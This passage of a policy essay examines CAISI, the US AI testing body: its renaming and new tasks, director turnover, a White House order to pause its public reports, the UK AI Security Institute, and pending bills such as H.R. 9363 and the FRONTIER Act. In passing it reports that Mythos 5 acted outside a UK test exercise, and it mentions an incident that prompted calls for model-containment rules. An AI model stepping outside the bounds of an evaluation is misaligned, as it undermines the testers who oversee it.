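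This charge relies on Stigler's idea that established companies welcome rules that keep out competitors. Suppose complying with the law costs every developer $20 million a year. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.2 percent of it, while one with $50 million would spend 40 percent. The smaller company might give up, which would leave the larger one with less competition.

But the plan applies to the most advanced developers, so it would affect a small company only if that company trained a model powerful enough to fall under the law. Its effect on competition therefore depends on where legislators set the threshold and whether the cost rises with a company's size. Anthropic would also have to accept inspectors and possible delays to its own models. Congress has not adopted the plan, so the kind of policy shift that Carpenter and Moss require for a diagnosis of capture has not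 happened. Mandatory testing would also give public testers the access that they now have to request. Such a law could still protect Anthropic from smaller rivals, so Sacks's objection is a better argument for setting the threshold carefully than for keeping the tests voluntary.

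## How governments change an AI safety body's mandate

Developers can refuse to let CAISI test a model, and the US government can also change CAISI's purpose. No statute defines its job, so officials don't need to ask Congress before they rename it, rewrite its tasks, replace its director or stop it from publishing. The Trump administration did all four between June 2025 and September 2026. CAISI kept testing models throughout, and lost more in influence and openness than in formal duties.

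### What a law can protect

Legislators who set up an agency can't watch it every day, and they know that their opponents may one day run it. *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, 1989) focuses on supervision. If an agency departs from the bargain in its founding law, the House, the Senate and the president normally all have to agree on a correction, so any one of them who likes the new policy can block the correction. Legislators therefore try to prevent departures by writing procedures into the law, such as rules on whom the agency must consult and what it must publish. These procedures also warn the law's supporters early if something is going wrong.

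Horn and Shepsle (1989), in a commentary on that article, stressed the other danger, that later politicians will undo the bargain themselves. A law can guard against this by making the agency more independent, for example by giving its head a fixed term. But independence also makes the agency's staff harder to control, so reducing one danger usually increases the other.

Suppose the amount an AI testing body publishes can range from 0 (nothing) to 10 (everything) and starts at 6. Politicians support any change that brings the amount closer to the level they prefer. After an election, the new president prefers 1, the House 4 and the Senate 7.

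| Basis of the body | What happens after the election | New level |
|---|---|---|
| Executive decision | The president orders a cut | 1 |
| Law that fixes the level at 6 | The president and the House want a cut, but the Senate blocks it | 6 |
| Law that leaves the level to the director | The president appoints a director who makes the cut. Both chambers would prefer 4, but the president vetoes their bill | 1 |

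Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, so a law that creates an office but leaves the important choices to its head protects little more than the office's existence. Even a precise law doesn't guarantee money. Congress wrote the asteroid target into law in 2005, and NASA still gave it a low priority.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Commerce Department created CAISI, originally called the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023 at President Biden's direction (Mitchell, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026). Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) traces the institute to the executive order on AI that Biden had signed shortly before. President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The institute continued after the revocation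 because the department had placed it inside NIST, an established agency, and the new leadership chose to keep it.

On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute and gave it a new list of tasks. In a department statement, he complained of "censorship and regulations" in the guise of national security and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The description was odd because the institute had no regulatory power and wrote only voluntary guidance.

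The table compares the department's original announcement of November 2023 with the list of June 2025.

| Founding job, 2023 | Closest task, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Help to develop standards for the safety, security and testing of AI models | Develop guidelines on the security of AI systems and help industry to write voluntary standards |
| Develop standards for authenticating AI-generated content | None |
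| Provide places to test models for new risks and address known impacts | Make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons |
| Work with universities, industry, government and civil society | Coordinate evaluations with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies, and serve as industry's main contact in government |
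| Align its work with similar institutes in allied countries | Oppose "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of American technology and ensure US dominance of international standards |
| None | Compare American and adversaries' AI systems and track international competition |
| None | Look for backdoors and other foreign influence in adversaries' systems |

The tasks no longer included the word "safety" or mentioned civil society. The founding announcement was short, though, so the omission of a subject doesn't prove that the institute ignored it. In 2024 it had already tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI for cyber and biological risks. The clearest changes are that the institute lost its work on AI-generated content and was given a new duty to defend American companies abroad.

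The renaming that followed Trump's "super intelligence" order of September 29, 2026, changed much less. NIST still lists the same six tasks as in June 2025, but it has replaced "AI" with "SI" and dropped two references to its Information Technology Laboratory. The list had named the laboratory as CAISI's partner on standards, and now refers only to "NIST staff".

### Two directors in three months

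In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead CAISI. Transformer reports that the White House removed him four days into the job, partly because it was hostile to Anthropic, which had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House acted after realising Burns had worked at Anthropic.

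The department's version was milder. A Commerce official told Mitchell that the department had decided "to move in a different direction", and Mitchell's sources said Burns was still completing the hiring process. The two versions differ on whether Burns had properly started, but not on the reversal.

If the press accounts are right, the objection was to one particular company, with which the administration was in a dispute, rather than to any director who had recently left a company that the office tests. A government could reasonably have that broader worry.

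Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. He resigned after about three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, also became acting head of CAISI. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, gives no reason for the resignation. A new director needs time to learn which developers cooperate and which tests can be trusted, so losing two directors in a row probably weakened CAISI even if there were good reasons for both departures.

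### The order to stop publishing

Transformer reports that in May 2026 the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without explaining why. On June 9 The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models.

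The details came from unnamed sources. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarised the Journal's story, the pause would last while the government carried out Executive Order 14409, which Trump had signed a week earlier. The pause applied to publication but not to testing, so CAISI could go on evaluating models and working with other agencies.

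On July 17, less than six weeks later, CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model released in mid-June. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with overall abilities similar to those of an OpenAI model from December 2025. Its safeguards let it help develop cyberattacks, and they blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models used for comparison.

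The order therefore can't have been a lasting ban on all evaluations. It may have ended by July, it may never have covered Chinese models, or officials may have made an exception. An exemption for Chinese models is plausible, because a report that ranks a Chinese model behind American ones suits the administration's aims. CAISI had also published critical assessments of the Chinese developer DeepSeek in September 2025 and May 2026. The GLM-5.2 assessment includes results for American models, but those models had been on sale for months. The administration doesn't appear to have published the order or announced its end, so the order may still apply to new American models.

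Some secrecy can be reasonable. A detailed report on a model's hacking skills could help attackers, and the government might want to warn the owners of vulnerable systems before publishing it. But these reasons only justify delaying or editing a report, and they apply to Chinese models too.

Without public reports, outsiders may learn what CAISI found only from the company it tested. After the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's new models, Anthropic announced that CAISI's researchers had tested its safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The claim may well be accurate, but Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, and readers had no CAISI report to check the claim against.

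The order also drew criticism from the president's own party. In a letter of June 26, the Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) asked Cairncross and the White House science adviser to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's reports had warned American businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. The GLM-5.2 assessment, published three weeks later, met his concern about warning businesses but not his concern about helping researchers.

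### Giving the work to someone else

A government can also leave an agency's task list unchanged but give the important work to other offices. Executive Order 14409 directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. It let the NSA's director decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. The NSA has more experience with classified cyber work than CAISI, whose task list covers only unclassified evaluations. Even so, some officials thought the order gave a new group a job CAISI was already doing, according to the Journal's sources.

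CAISI also had little influence on the biggest decisions about particular models, including the June export restrictions on Anthropic's models, which lasted about two weeks, and a delay to OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the Anthropic model could do and later held technical meetings with the company. But Transformer attributes the restored access to pressure from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), Wiles had not usually dealt with AI policy but took seriously Bessent's concern about what Mythos could do to the financial sector.

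Technical testers shouldn't necessarily make such decisions, because export controls also involve trade and diplomacy. But it is worrying that their findings seem to have had so little influence. An agency can keep its staff and duties and still lose its purpose if nobody with power waits for its results before deciding.

On October 4, 2026, President Trump announced another body, the Super Intelligence Force. It would report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities and on the federal government's responsibility (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, Scott Kupor and defence undersecretary Emil Michael, and its members include the vice president and David Sacks.

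The force adopted its charter on October 15. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the 120 days run from that date, in which case they end on February 12, 2027. The force has asked the president's science advisers for a study of cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". It did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting, but its leaders warned companies not to delay reporting incidents. Michael is to build a system for AI companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and similar problems.

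That system could overlap with the work of CAISI, which is officially industry's main contact in government. The force might also help CAISI, since a report by senior officials could recommend a stronger role for it. But a temporary body that the president created by announcement is even easier to redirect than CAISI, and it can't build the experience that testing requires.

### Britain's new name

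The United Kingdom was the first to rename its institute. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. In February 2025, seven months after Labour took office, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

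Kyle said that the institute's work would not change, and its later output largely supports this. UK AISI still tests models before release, and its research on chatbots and political opinions goes beyond a narrow focus on security. The institute also moved closer to the intelligence services. Transformer reports that a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, became its interim director in September 2025.

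UK AISI has no more legal protection than CAISI. Kyle said in November 2024 that he would turn it into a body at arm's length from ministers, but it is still part of the science ministry. It has done better than CAISI since 2025 more because of its funding and political support than its legal position, and a future government could withdraw both.

### The case for letting governments decide

Elected governments are entitled to set priorities. Biden created the institute without a vote in Congress, so Trump had little reason to treat its original purpose as binding. A testing body that no elected politician could redirect would also be hard to correct if it focused on the wrong risks.

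CAISI's first-year record supports a generous reading of the new mandate. Axios noted that many had expected CAISI to turn from safety to speeding up AI, but it kept testing and signed agreements with three more developers in May 2026. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie reported that Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the 2025 change a continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name". But Carson said this in the week of the renaming, a year before the order to stop publishing.

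The narrower focus may be an improvement. An office of about 30 people can't study every harm AI might cause, and governments have classified information about weapons and cyberattacks that outside researchers lack. Bias and misinformation are also politically divisive, and an office that avoids them is more likely to survive the next election. UK AISI made a similar choice under a centre-left government, which suggests that a government can have reasons other than hostility to safety work for narrowing the focus.

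The word "demonstrable" is the weak point in CAISI's mandate, because a tester that looks only for risks people have already demonstrated will be late to find new ones. When UK AISI tested Mythos 5, the model acted outside the exercise, which the test was not designed to measure. The mandate lists cyber, biological and chemical risks only as examples, so CAISI can study such behaviour, but a director who wants to avoid the subject can cite the same wording.

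The argument from democracy is also stronger for changes the government announces openly, and an elected government that wants credit for its priorities has no good reason to hide them. Lutnick announced the June 2025 tasks publicly, so voters and legislators could object. The public learned of the publication order from a newspaper that cited unnamed officials, and a White House spokeswoman said only that many agencies contribute to the president's AI agenda.

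### Would the bills in Congress help?

The bill that has made the most progress is H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee approved 29 to 0 on June 25, 2026. It would establish the body by law within NIST and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, its fourth name.

The table applies the June 16 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) to the events of the past two years. The committee later replaced that text with a version containing what it called conforming and technical changes.

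| Event | Would the bill have prevented it? |
|---|---|
| New name and tasks | Mostly, because the law would fix the name and the main duties |
| Removal of a director after four days | No. The commerce secretary appoints the director, who has no fixed term |
| Order to stop publishing | No. The director "may" publish evaluations but doesn't have to |
| Small part in decisions about models | Partly. The White House would have to include the director in its discussions of AI policy between agencies |
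| Transfer of testing to other agencies | No |

The most useful provisions are the seat in White House discussions and the right to send assessments directly to the National Security Council. They wouldn't force anyone to follow CAISI's advice, but senior officials would find it harder to say they had never seen it.

Other provisions would also weaken the center. It could not publish information from a developer without the developer's consent, so the law would give companies control over disclosure. The center would also expire five years after enactment unless the House, the Senate and the president agreed to renew it. That would favor the law's opponents, unlike in the earlier example, where a politician who wanted to keep the law could block any change to it.

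The bill's purpose has also changed along with the politics. In 2024, a House committee approved a similar bill that aimed for American leadership in evaluating the "robustness, resilience, and safety" of AI systems, according to Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee*. The 2026 text mentions only the evaluation of AI systems. But the committee broadened the work in other ways by accepting amendments on standards for AI agents, research into how models reach their answers, and tracking AI that does AI research by itself.

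H.R. 9363 would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to approve the money each year. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called the amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the limit on hiring technical experts, which the June 16 text sets at 15. The House Science Committee's chairman, Brian Babin, promised to work on the funding later.

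The *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, a Senate bill by Todd Young and Maria Cantwell, would also put the center into law within NIST. It lists 17 functions, from testing methods and the labelling of AI-generated content to a list of occupations that need training in AI. The long list protects more subjects on paper, but a small office couldn't do them all. Its director could give the least welcome functions little money or staff without breaking the law, so they could lose priority without any change to the mandate.

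The more ambitious Great American AI Act, which Obernolte drafted with the Democrat Lori Trahan, would provide $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop. It would move CAISI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary would still appoint the director. The sponsors circulated the bill as a discussion draft and have since tried to pass parts of it separately.

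One of those parts is the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on July 23. It would require the largest developers to undergo independent audits and report serious incidents (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte (2026), in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*). These duties would bind companies directly, so they would continue even if a president sidelined CAISI. After an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, co-sponsor Suhas Subramanyam pressed for a committee vote in September and for new rules on containing models (Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee that month.

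Some legislators have discussed moving CAISI to another department. The Energy Department has national security laboratories and an agreement with AI companies on supercomputing, while the State Department has expertise in diplomacy and the Pentagon in military uses. H.R. 9363 would only allow the commerce secretary to study a move within the Commerce Department, and according to Transformer, a move is unlikely soon. A transfer could give CAISI better equipment and remove the conflict with Commerce's job of promoting business. But it would do little to prevent a change of mandate, because the president appoints the head of every department.

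A duty to publish would protect CAISI better than moving it to another institution. Congress could require a public summary of every evaluation within, say, 90 days of a model's release, with dangerous details removed, and make officials explain any longer delay to a committee. Publication would also ease the trade-off that Horn and Shepsle described. A fixed term protects bad directors as much as good ones, but published results would let outsiders notice both political interference and poor testing.

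None of these bills appears to have become law by early December 2026. Any that have not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.
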